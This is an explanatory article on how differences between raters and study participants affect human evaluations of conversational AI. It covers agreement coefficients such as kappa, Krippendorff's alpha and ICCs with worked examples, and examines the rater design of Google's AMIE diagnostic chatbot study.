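# How differences between raters and participants affect human evaluation of conversational AI

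## What can vary when people judge a conversation with an AI?

In human evaluation of conversational AI, people score what an AI system wrote in a conversation on whether it was correct, safe, clear or considerate. Researchers rely on human evaluation because automatic tests measure these qualities poorly. But raters often disagree, and the AI may also do better or worse depending on who is talking to it.

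In an invented example, a woman who has had a headache for four days describes it to a medical chatbot. The chatbot asks six questions, suggests a tension headache, recommends a common painkiller and lists the symptoms for which she should go to hospital. Two doctors then read the chat and score its quality from 1 to 5. Doctor A gives it a 5, Doctor B gives it a 3, and the woman gives it a 4.

Those scores could have several explanations. Doctor B may give low scores to everything. Or she may score most chats generously but have marked this one down because the chatbot never asked what other medicines the woman takes. She may have been tired when she read it, and would give it a 4 tomorrow. The woman may have been scoring whether she felt listened to, which neither doctor could know. And if someone else with the same headache had typed less, or had not mentioned a stiff neck, the chatbot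 might have given worse advice, and the doctors would have rated a different chat.

A rater scores an AI's answers or conversations, and a participant talks to the AI in a study, either as a real user or as an actor. The woman is both. An item is the answer or conversation being scored, and a rubric is the written criteria and scale that raters apply to it. Inter-rater variability is the difference between the scores that different raters give the same item, here 5, 3 and 4. Intra-rater variability is the difference between one rater's scores for the same item on two occasions, such as Doctor B's 3 tonight and 4 tomorrow. Inter-participant variability is the difference in how the AI performs because different people talk to it. This difference arises in the conversation itself, so nobody can detect it by scoring one transcript more carefully.

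### Scoring from inside the conversation and from outside

In some studies, the person who had the conversation scores it, while in others, outsiders score a transcript. In a medical chat, for example, the participant knows what she meant, what she left out and whether the reply dealt with her worry, but she usually cannot tell whether the diagnosis is sound. A doctor reading the transcript can check the medical advice and score many chats with the same rubric, but knows only what the transcript contains.

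Patients and outside raters can judge the same medical consultation quite differently. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, filmed appointments in English general practices and asked patients to score the doctor's communication straight afterwards. Four doctors with experience of teaching communication skills then scored 56 of the videos. The correlation between the patients' scores and the doctors' average was 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Patients usually thought well of a consultation when the doctors did, but they also gave 75 or more out of 100 to eight of the 19 consultations the doctors scored lowest. Burt and colleagues suspect that some patients hold back from criticising a doctor they depend on. People may be less reluctant to criticise a chatbot, so the result may not fully apply to conversations with AI. Burt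 and colleagues also say that an outsider misses the patient's history, what she understood, and what she brought to the conversation, and this probably does apply to AI.

Comparisons using chatbots have found similar results. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) started with 1,920 chats in which participants had acted out an emotional situation with one of four older chatbots and then scored the result. They paid outsiders to score the same chats, three to a chat. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.32 for individual chats. Only the participants' scores showed that performance depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy. When the scores were averaged by system, the correlation rose to 0.97, although the rank-order correlation was only 0.61 and, with so few averages, could have been chance. Outsiders may therefore be good enough at telling a strong chatbot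 from a weak one but still poor at finding the conversations that went badly.

The gap remained with the more capable GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) asked outsiders to score chats as if they had been the user. The outsiders' scores for the conversation's likeability correlated with the users' own at 0.14 for chats about personal feelings and 0.35 for chats about factual topics. In one chat about a tax return, the user gave the AI 2 out of 5 for matching their way of speaking, while three outsiders gave it an average of 4.33. The user had begun formally and drifted towards the AI's chatty style. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the outsiders noticed the two styles converging, while the user noticed having to adjust. The correlations were also low partly because the outsiders agreed poorly with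 each other, which limits how strongly their scores can correlate with the users'.

How well an outsider can judge a conversation from its transcript also depends on the quality being rated. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 124 crowd workers score 200 written conversations about which film to watch, with about five workers scoring each conversation. They estimated what share of the variation in a single worker's scores reflected real differences between conversations. The share was 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for humanness. Averaging five workers' scores raised it to 0.69 for accuracy but only to 0.41 for humanness. Both speakers in these conversations were human, so the figures are at best a rough guide to AI chats. Still, rapport is plausibly harder to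 judge from a transcript than whether someone got a decent recommendation.

### Three ways in which raters differ

Suppose Doctor A and Doctor B go on to score two more chats.

| Chat | Doctor A | Doctor B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Rash | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Back pain | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Doctor B scores one point lower than Doctor A on average. This reflects rater strictness, a steady tendency to score lower or higher than others across all items. Adding a point to each of her scores removes the average difference, but she is still a point below Doctor A on the headache and the rash, and is now two points above him on the back pain. These remaining differences are rater-by-case disagreement, meaning disagreement about particular items after allowing for each rater's strictness. Suppose she scores the headache chat again a month later, having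 forgotten it, and gives it a 4. Then part of the original gap came from inconsistency in her own scoring, rather than from strictness or a settled opinion about the chat.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about unwanted variability in professional judgement, describes three kinds of variability, called level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book illustrates them with two criminal court judges. One judge passes longer sentences on average (level noise). The two would also rank the same ten defendants differently, because each is harder on some offences than on others (pattern noise). Either might decide differently when tired or in a hurry (occasion noise). In one study they describe, the average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by three and a half years on average.

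The quantities combine as squares. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, who apply the book to cancer doctors, give the formula:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

A panel with level noise of 0.6 points and pattern noise of 0.8 points therefore has total noise of 1 point, not 1.4. Occasion noise has no term of its own because the book treats it as part of pattern noise, and also because nobody can separate a rater's lasting view of an item from the effect of her mood that day if each rater scores each item only once.

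*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) equates level noise with differences between raters and pattern noise with one rater's inconsistency. This is too loose, because pattern noise can be a stable disagreement between raters. Two doctors who each give the same scores every time can still disagree about which chats are good.

People often change their own judgments when asked again. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 cases more than once. In 17 of the cases at least 10% of the answers reversed, and in one case more than 40% did. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. Ratings in the middle of the scale changed more than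 very good or very bad ones, which is a problem when comparing AI systems whose answers are mostly decent.

Strictness is the easiest of the three to cancel out. If Doctor B scores the chats of two competing systems, her strictness lowers both systems' scores by about the same amount, so the difference between them barely changes. Her particular objections do not cancel out this way, because they may apply mostly to one system.

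Calling the variation "noise" also implies that it is unwanted. That is reasonable for prison sentences, but in the headache chat, Doctor B may be right that the chatbot should have asked about other medicines. If so, her rating of 3 contains information that averaging would dilute.

### What depends on the scores

Researchers rank AI systems by scores from a few people, and companies cite such scores when they argue that a system is safe. Developers also train models on human ratings, rewarding the kinds of answers that raters preferred. Because human raters are slow and expensive, many teams use a second AI model as an automated judge and check its scores against a smaller set of human scores.

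Errors in the human scores pass into all of this. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for yes-or-no verdicts. Let θ be the true share of acceptable answers, s the share of acceptable answers that raters pass, and α the share of unacceptable answers that they pass by mistake. The share they pass overall is then

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

and a researcher who takes the raters' word as truth reports r when the right figure is θ. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, and raters pass 97% of the safe answers and 30% of the dangerous ones. They will pass 96.3% of all answers. The reported danger rate is 3.7%, nearly four times the real one, even though the raters missed almost a third of the dangerous answers. Scoring more answers does not help, because the error is systematic. A researcher who knows s and α can work back to the truth with θ = (r − α)/(s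 − α), but to know them she needs some independent way of telling which answers really were dangerous.

In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, noise in the human labels of two test sets changed the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT, often by statistically significant amounts.

Differences between raters also affect automated judges, though less visibly. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, compared its automated judge with the consensus of several human raters. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human raters agreed with one another much less, so the judge matched a consensus that individual raters often disagreed with. Checking a judge against one person's ratings is even riskier,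 because a model that matches single ratings has probably fitted noise, as Müller and colleagues warn.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are between raters and over time for the same raters. Validity is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Scores that change with every new rater cannot be valid measures of much, but raters can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing.

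In the filmed consultations, the correlation between doctors' and patients' scores was only 0.29. The average of the four doctors' scores was fairly reliable, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means perfectly reproducible, and when Burt and colleagues corrected for the remaining unreliability, the correlation rose only to 0.33. Adding more doctors would not have closed the gap, because doctors and patients were judging related but different things. The doctors scored how well the consultation followed professional standards, while the patients reported how it had gone for them. Neither is the true score, and Röttele, Schlett and colleagues (2021) point out in *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication* that no gold standard exists for this kind of communication.

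Fluent writing can make ratings less valid, because people tend to take text that is easy to read as true, and chatbots write very readable text. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine measured factual correctness or completeness by asking raters for an overall impression on a scale. Raters could agree perfectly on such a scale while all responding to how well an answer is written rather than whether it is correct or complete. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one.

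### The OSCE and the patient actor

Medical schools met many of these problems decades before today's chatbots. In older exams, a student saw one patient in front of one examiner, but performance with one patient poorly predicted performance with another. In the 1970s, Ronald Harden and colleagues introduced the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* (Rangiah, 2026) describes the modern form. Candidates rotate through timed stations, usually 5 to 15 minutes each, and perform a set task at each one, such as taking a history or breaking bad news. At many stations they meet a patient actor trained to play a scripted case, including the history and the emotions, in the same way for every candidate. Examiners score with a checklist, an overall rating scale or both.

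Each part of the design reduces a source of variation. The script keeps the patient consistent, using several stations keeps one unlucky case from deciding the result, and changing examiners between stations limits the effect of one strict examiner. Examiners still differ in strictness, and there are still differences between actors. Rangiah lists both among the format's weaknesses.

AI researchers have borrowed the format, most prominently in Google's study of its diagnostic chatbot AMIE. It lets them give an AI and a human doctor the same case, which they can't do with real patients, but it is less realistic. An actor can say whether the questions felt rushed or the explanation was clear, but she isn't ill and has nothing to fear from the diagnosis. She also volunteers what the script tells her to, while a real patient may forget a crucial detail.

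### Usual practice in health care

Most studies use a much simpler design. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people scored the medical output of large language models. ("Reliability" in the title means the trustworthiness of the AI's answers, not agreement between raters.) In 51 of these studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Of the 68 studies with a classifiable panel, 47 used five raters or fewer, and 22 of those used only one or two. Nine studies mixed clinicians with other people, such as patients, students or researchers.

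With one rater, it is impossible to separate the rater's strictness from the chatbot's quality. An average of 3.2 could mean a mediocre chatbot or a strict cardiologist. Two or three raters from the same specialty will reveal differences in strictness, but their shared training may lead them to overlook the same problems, and their agreement could then be mistaken for evidence of quality. Yang and colleagues also found that clinicians were scoring how understandable or empathetic an answer would be to patients. Twenty-seven of the studies assessed understandability, most of them without a patient or other layperson on the panel.

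## How is agreement between raters measured?

Researchers usually summarize the agreement between raters with a single number called an agreement coefficient. The many available coefficients can give very different values for the same scores, often because their formulas treat rater strictness differently. In this invented example, two raters score four dialogues with a chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Dialogue | Rater A | Rater B | Mean |
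|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If one rater scores every dialogue two points below another, the two raters rank the dialogues identically but never give the same score. Their measured agreement can be perfect, poor or worse than chance, depending on the coefficient.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same score or label. It is easy to understand but doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Two raters who each independently passed a random 90% of answers would agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

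Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

For each category, the share of items that one rater puts there is multiplied by the share that the other rater puts there. The sum of these products is Pe, the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals the level expected by chance, and negative when it is lower.

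*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) uses the example of two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, who each sorted 149 Winnipeg patients into certain, probable, possible or unlikely multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43%. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 cases certain, and the New Orleans neurologist called 44 certain. Chance alone would produce 28% agreement, given how often each neurologist used each class, so kappa is (0.43 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or 0.21.

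In the four dialogues, 3 is the only score both raters use, and each gives it once. Pe is therefore 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and kappa is (0 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625), or −0.07.

Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups of raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula. For item i, with n raters of whom nij choose category j, the agreement is

Pi = Σ nij(nij − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

In Fleiss' kappa, Pi is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item. If two of three raters call an answer safe and the third calls it unsafe, one pair in three agrees. The average of Pi over all items replaces Po. Pe is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all labels. In the four dialogues, the scores 1 to 5 make up 1/8, 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8 of the labels, so Pe is 14/64, or 0.22, and Fleiss' kappa is −0.28.

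Neither kappa counts close scores as partial agreement. If Rater B scored one point below Rater A instead of two, Cohen's kappa would fall from −0.07 to −0.33, because the two raters would use more of the same scores and would be expected to match more often by chance. Weighted kappa treats close scores as partial agreement. With squared distances as weights, it is 0.20 for the two-point gap and 0.50 for the one-point gap.

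### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between scores given to the same item. De is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated as the average disagreement between any two scores in the data, whichever items they belong to. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, which makes it popular for crowdsourced studies where each person rates only a few items.

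The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement between two ratings, and this choice affects the result. For categories, disagreement is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For ordinal scores, it is the squared difference between their ranks, after ranking all the scores together. For interval scores, where each step on the scale counts as equal, it is the squared difference between the scores. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) calculates alpha for one set of data from four observers and gets 0.74 when treating the values as categories, 0.82 as ordinal scores and 0.85 as interval scores.

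In the four dialogues, the two scores for each dialogue differ by 2, so Do is 2² = 4. The eight scores form 28 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 96, so De is 96/28 = 3.43. Interval alpha is 1 − 4/3.43, or about −0.17. It is negative because two scores for the same dialogue are further apart, on average, than two scores picked at random.

### Three intraclass correlations

An intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that reflects differences between items. Each score is treated as the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, the rater's strictness and a remainder, which contains rater-by-case disagreement and occasion noise. The three common single-rater versions differ in how they handle strictness:

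- **One-way ICC** = item variance / (item variance + all variance within items). This version takes no account of who gave which score, so strictness counts as noise.
- **ICC(2,1)** = item variance / (item variance + strictness variance + remainder). This measures absolute agreement.
- **ICC(3,1)** = item variance / (item variance + remainder). This measures consistency and leaves strictness out.

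The "1" in ICC(2,1) means that the figure is the reliability of a single rater's scores. ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the mean of k raters' scores and is normally higher.

To estimate these shares, researchers calculate mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. With n = 4 dialogues and k = 2 raters, they are:

| Mean square | Calculation | Value |
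|---|---|---|
| Between dialogues (MSB) | 2 × (1² + 0² + 1² + 0²) / 3 | 1.33 |
| Within dialogues (MSW) | 8 × 1² / 4 | 2 |
| Between raters (MSR) | 4 × (1² + 1²) / 1 | 8 |
| Error (MSE) | 0 / 3 | 0 |

The first row uses the distance between each dialogue's mean and the overall mean of 3. The second uses the distance between each of the eight scores and its dialogue's mean, and this distance is always 1. The third uses the distance between each of the two raters' means and the overall mean. The error is zero because the dialogue and the rater's strictness fully account for every score.

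The formulas, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) give them in *Intraclass correlation*, then produce three very different results:

One-way ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSW) = (1.33 − 2) / (1.33 + 2) = −0.20

ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSR − MSE)) = 1.33 / (1.33 + 0.5 × 8) = 0.25

ICC(3,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE) = 1.33 / 1.33 = 1.00

### Kendall's tau-b

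Kendall's tau-b compares rankings. Take every pair of dialogues and count the pairs that both raters put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). Then count the pairs that only Rater A ties (TA) and only Rater B ties (TB):

τb = (C − D) / √[(C + D + TA)(C + D + TB)]

The four dialogues make six pairs. Both raters tie dialogues 2 and 4, so that pair doesn't count, and they order the other five the same way. Tau-b is 5 / √(5 × 5), or 1.00.

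The next table adds what would happen if Rater B were only one point stricter than Rater A.

| Coefficient | B two points lower | B one point lower |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | −0.17 | 0.42 |
| One-way ICC | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| ICC(3,1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
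| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### What a negative alpha means

Raters A and B agree exactly on which dialogues are better and by how much, and their alpha is negative only because one is stricter than the other. A negative alpha therefore doesn't necessarily mean that raters hold opposing views about which answers are good.

Liljequist and colleagues' equations show how this happens for the one-way ICC in a crossed design, meaning a study in which every rater scores every item. The formula then estimates

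(item variance − strictness variance/k) / (total variance − strictness variance/k)

so it turns negative once the strictness variance is more than k times the item variance. In the example, the estimated strictness variance is 2 and the item variance 0.67, and 2 is more than 2 × 0.67. Interval alpha behaves in almost the same way because, as Hughes (2021) shows in *krippendorffsalpha*, it is essentially the one-way ICC. Small-sample adjustments explain why one is −0.17 and the other −0.20.

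Liljequist and colleagues call the one-way ICC invalid and misleading when raters differ in strictness, and recommend reporting both ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1). If ICC(3,1) is much higher than ICC(2,1), the raters probably differ in strictness. If both are low, the raters disagree about particular items, or the items hardly differ. Alpha alone cannot distinguish these cases. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of −0.203 among three psychiatrists as "worse than chance", but that value alone does not show that the psychiatrists held opposing views. A slightly negative coefficient can also arise by chance in a small sample.

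### A real case of conflicting coefficients

Müller and colleagues' study of film-recommendation dialogues produced a similar conflict. They kept 117 of their 124 raters, removing those who failed attention checks, finished implausibly fast or could not recognise a nonsensical dialogue. Each of the 200 dialogues received four to eight sets of ratings on 18 scales, for a total of 1,053 sets.

The one-way ICC was 0.00 on 17 of the 18 scales, which would suggest that the scores were unrelated to the dialogues. The single-rater figures quoted earlier, from 0.12 to 0.30, come from a second model with a separate term for each rater's strictness. Müller and colleagues conclude that the raters picked up real differences between dialogues, but differences in strictness had hidden them.

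The higher figures are plausible, but differences in rater strictness probably do not explain the zeros. The formula for the higher figures includes strictness variance in the denominator, so they measure absolute agreement, as ICC(2,1) does, and differences in strictness lower them too. Each rater scored nine dialogues drawn at random from the 200, plus the nonsensical one, so the design was not crossed and different dialogues mostly had different raters. In such a design, the one-way ICC and ICC(2,1) should be nearly the same.

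Müller and colleagues also calculated ordinal alpha, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.28. They believe ordinal alpha discounts strictness, so they take these values as support for their explanation. But ordinal alpha ranks all the raters' scores together instead of ranking each rater's scores separately, so it still counts differences in strictness as disagreement. For the four dialogues above, it is −0.22, even lower than interval alpha. If strictness had reduced the one-way ICC to zero, it should have reduced ordinal alpha to around zero too.

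A problem in fitting the one-way model seems more likely. For example, the software may have wrongly estimated the dialogue variance as zero. Müller and colleagues have released their data and code, so other researchers can check this.

### When nearly every answer is safe

Kappa has a different problem with safety labels, because most chatbot answers are safe. In another invented example, two raters label 100 answers:

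| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 94 | 2 | 96 |
| A: unsafe | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 95% of the answers. But chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.9324, so kappa is only (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) = 0.26. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.26. If each rater had called half of the answers unsafe, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

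This is the prevalence problem, which *Whose Safety?* (2026) traces to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. If both raters give every item the same label, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. One alternative is Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, its chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters call unsafe. Here π is 0.035, chance agreement is 0.07 and AC1 is 0.95.

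The same thing happens with real clinicians. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians used specific criteria to check chatbot replies to simulated users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Only about 5% of replies contained the required safety disclaimer. The clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a reply contained it, but kappa was 0.274, while AC1 was 0.920.

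Kappa can also mislead researchers who use it to find the criteria that raters struggle with most. It was lowest (0.206) for whether a reply avoided moralising, although the clinicians agreed on 85.9% of those judgements. They agreed least (75.1%) on whether the reply recognised the crisis, yet kappa was higher there (0.332). Rein and colleagues therefore consider AC1 the more accurate summary of agreement when one label is much more common than the others.

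That is reasonable for measuring how often clinicians give the same verdict, but less reassuring if the aim is to find rare cases. The disclaimer figures imply that when one clinician found a disclaimer, another found it only about three times in ten. In the invented example, the two raters flagged six answers as unsafe between them, but both flagged only one. An AC1 of 0.95 does not show this disagreement, which matters because the purpose of a safety test is to find unsafe answers.

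A simple remedy is to report agreement on the unsafe label separately. This is twice the number of answers that both raters called unsafe, divided by the total number of unsafe labels they gave: 2 × 1 / (4 + 3) = 0.29. Reporting percent agreement too helps show whether raters really disagree or lopsided labels have distorted the coefficient. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports it alongside alpha and kappa.

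### What counts as good agreement?

Researchers often use one of three sets of cut-offs to describe agreement coefficients in words. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of pharmacists' work in German hospitals, uses both Cicchetti's and Krippendorff's.

| Cut-offs | Usual coefficient | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Below 0 poor; 0–0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; 0.81–1 almost perfect |
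| Cicchetti | ICC | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 or more excellent |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | Below 0.67 poor; 0.67–0.79 moderate, enough for tentative conclusions; 0.80 or more high |

A coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" on the first scale, "good" on the second and too low even for tentative conclusions on the third. The scales are meant for different coefficients, but interval alpha and the one-way ICC have nearly the same value, so a researcher could describe the same scores as good or poor depending on which coefficient she reported.

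These cut-offs are conventions, and there is no theoretical reason why agreement should become good at 0.61. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis data. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents their scale alongside Altman's version, which labels values up to 0.20 "poor" instead of "slight", and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on the use.

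A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for how much the items differ. Suppose the item variance is 1 and the strictness variance and remainder add up to 0.5. ICC(2,1) is then 0.67. If the same raters score chatbots whose answers are all fairly good, and do so just as carefully, the item variance might shrink to 0.25 while the other 0.5 stays the same. ICC(2,1) would then fall to 0.33, and Cicchetti's label for the raters would drop from good to poor.

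Estimates of agreement from small studies are less certain. Hughes reanalysed an example from Krippendorff, which has four observers and only 12 items, and found a 95% confidence interval for alpha of 0.46 to 1.00. On Landis and Koch's scale, this ranges from moderate to almost perfect agreement. Removing one item, to which the observers had given four different values, raised alpha from 0.74 to 0.86. Confidence intervals are therefore more informative than verbal labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, recommends always reporting them.

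### Which coefficient suits which use?

If the scores themselves matter, the natural choice is ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement. For instance, a developer might release a chatbot only if its dialogues score at least 3. In the first example, Rater A would pass all four dialogues and Rater B only one, so an ICC(3,1) of 1.00 would be misleading. If each rater scores only some of the items, as in most crowdsourced studies, the mean-square formulas above do not apply directly. Researchers can instead fit a model with separate terms for items and raters, as Müller and colleagues did, or use interval alpha.

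Differences in how strictly raters score don't distort a ranking as long as the same raters score everything. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that consistency is enough for choosing the highest- and lowest-rated faces from a set. ICC(3,1) is suitable if the size of the differences matters, and tau-b if only the order does. But if a different group of raters scores each chatbot, the better chatbot can get the lower score because its raters are stricter, so absolute agreement matters even for a ranking.

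No single coefficient is enough for pass/fail safety labels. Percent agreement shows how often raters give the same verdict, kappa or alpha shows how far their agreement exceeds chance, and agreement on the unsafe label shows whether they flag the same answers as unsafe. AC1 is useful for comparing criteria that chatbots meet at very different rates. Readers can calculate all of these figures from the full two-by-two table, which takes up little more space than any one of them.

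## What did Google's study of a diagnostic chatbot show about its own judges?

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that Google developed to interview and diagnose patients. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) compared it with 20 primary care doctors in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, a preprint posted that January, and found that it did better on most measures. The final version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* in April 2025.

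Google built the first AMIE on PaLM 2, a language model it has long since replaced, so the scores are weak evidence about current medical chatbots. The study's design is still a useful case study because it handles some differences between raters very well but cannot detect others.

### One actor, two consultations

Twenty patient actors, ten in Canada and ten in India, took part in an OSCE by text chat. For each scenario, one actor consulted both AMIE and a doctor from the actor's own country, in random order, for up to 20 minutes each. Nobody told the actors which was which, and both AMIE and the doctors had instructions not to reveal whether they were human.

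The actor then scored each consultation on 26 "axes", such as politeness and listening. AMIE and the doctor each wrote a ranked list of three to ten possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. Specialists read both transcripts and both sets of answers, again in random order and without knowing which came from AMIE, and scored them on 32 axes. They also had the scenario's answer key, which included the correct diagnosis.

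In this crossover design, the same people judge both sides of each comparison, so differences in strictness largely cancel out, but a preference for one side's style does not. AMIE wrote much longer and more structured replies than the doctors, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this limited the blinding. A rater who likes long replies would consistently favour AMIE, and one who recognised and distrusted AI writing would favour the doctors. In the published peer review of *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2025), the referee Peter Szolovits pointed out that the researchers could have asked the actors to guess whether they had been talking to AMIE or a doctor. The answers would have given some idea of how well the blinding worked.

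The actors were also unusual patients because they knew what a competent medical interview looks like. They were medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and nurse practitioners, but Tu and colleagues present their scores as the view of lay participants.

Even a trained actor can give two interviewers different information. In one published example, an actor played a 45-year-old woman who had had chest pain. She told the doctor, but not AMIE, that the pain came on while she was walking home after lunch, a clue to angina. She told AMIE that she had had gallstones five years earlier, but left this out when the doctor asked about her medical conditions. The answer key listed gallbladder disease as a plausible alternative diagnosis. Both AMIE and the doctor ranked a heart problem first, so the omissions probably did no harm. But part of any difference between two consultations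 may come from what the actor happened to mention.

### What changed between the two versions

| | Preprint, 2024 | *Nature*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 149 | 159 |
| Origin of scenarios | India 75, Canada 60, UK 14 | India 75, Canada 70, UK 14 |
| Pool of specialists | 23 (India 14, North America 6, UK 3) | 33 (India 18, North America 12, UK 3) |
| Specialists per scenario | 1 | 3 |
| Score used | The one specialist's | Median or majority of three |
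| Specialist axes on which AMIE was significantly better | 28 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Actor axes on which AMIE was significantly better | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 |

Peer review prompted both changes. One referee called the lack of information about double scoring and reliability testing "a major weakness for all expert rater outcomes", so the researchers collected three specialists' scores for every scenario. The same referee objected that nearly all the simulated patients had a disease, whereas most primary care consists of ruling disease out. The researchers therefore added ten scenarios with no new worrying diagnosis, such as resolved constipation and headaches from lack of sleep.

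The results for AMIE improved slightly, but it would be wrong to credit the extra specialists. AMIE also gained an axis (respecting the patient's privacy) in the actors' scores, even though a single actor scored each pair of consultations in both versions. The ten new scenarios are the most obvious explanation for that gain, and they could also have contributed to the two axes that AMIE gained among the specialists (avoiding inappropriate treatments and giving appropriate advice about follow-up).

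Extra raters can also increase the number of significant results without changing anyone's view of AMIE, because the median of three scores is usually less noisy than a single score, which makes a real difference easier to detect. The researchers could separate the two effects by reanalysing the original 149 scenarios with all three specialists' scores.

The count of axes is a crude measure because it includes every statistically significant difference, regardless of size. The significance test also treats the scenarios as independent, although 20 actors covered 159 of them, or about eight each. An actor who liked AMIE's style probably liked it in all eight, so the actors' scores provide less evidence than 159 independent comparisons would. Only one actor scored each scenario, so there is no way to check whether another would have agreed.

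### How closely the specialists agreed

The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) reports how closely the three specialists agreed on each axis. Agreement ranged from 0.51, for asking about the patient's medicines, to 0.91, for explaining things comprehensively. On 31 of the 32 axes it was above 0.6, which is "substantial" or better on Landis and Koch's scale.

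These figures measure how often the specialists agreed on whether AMIE did at least as well as the doctor, rather than on the scores themselves. The researchers first reduced each specialist's pair of scores to a yes-or-no verdict on that question, so a specialist who gave AMIE 5 and the doctor 4 agrees perfectly with one who gave them both a 2. This is reasonable for a study whose main question is which side did better, but the figures cannot show how much the specialists differed in strictness, or how far a single specialist's score of 4 can be trusted.

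The coefficient is Randolph's kappa, which has the same form as the kappas described earlier but sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is always 0.5, so

κ = (Po − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2Po − 1

A kappa of 0.51 therefore means that two specialists gave the same verdict about 76% of the time, and 0.91 means about 96%.

The researchers chose Randolph's kappa because on several axes specialists rarely rated AMIE worse than the doctor, so Krippendorff's alpha would have had the prevalence problem. But Randolph's kappa has the opposite weakness, because it would still be 0.81, or "almost perfect", if each specialist said "at least as good" for a random 95% of scenarios without reading anything.

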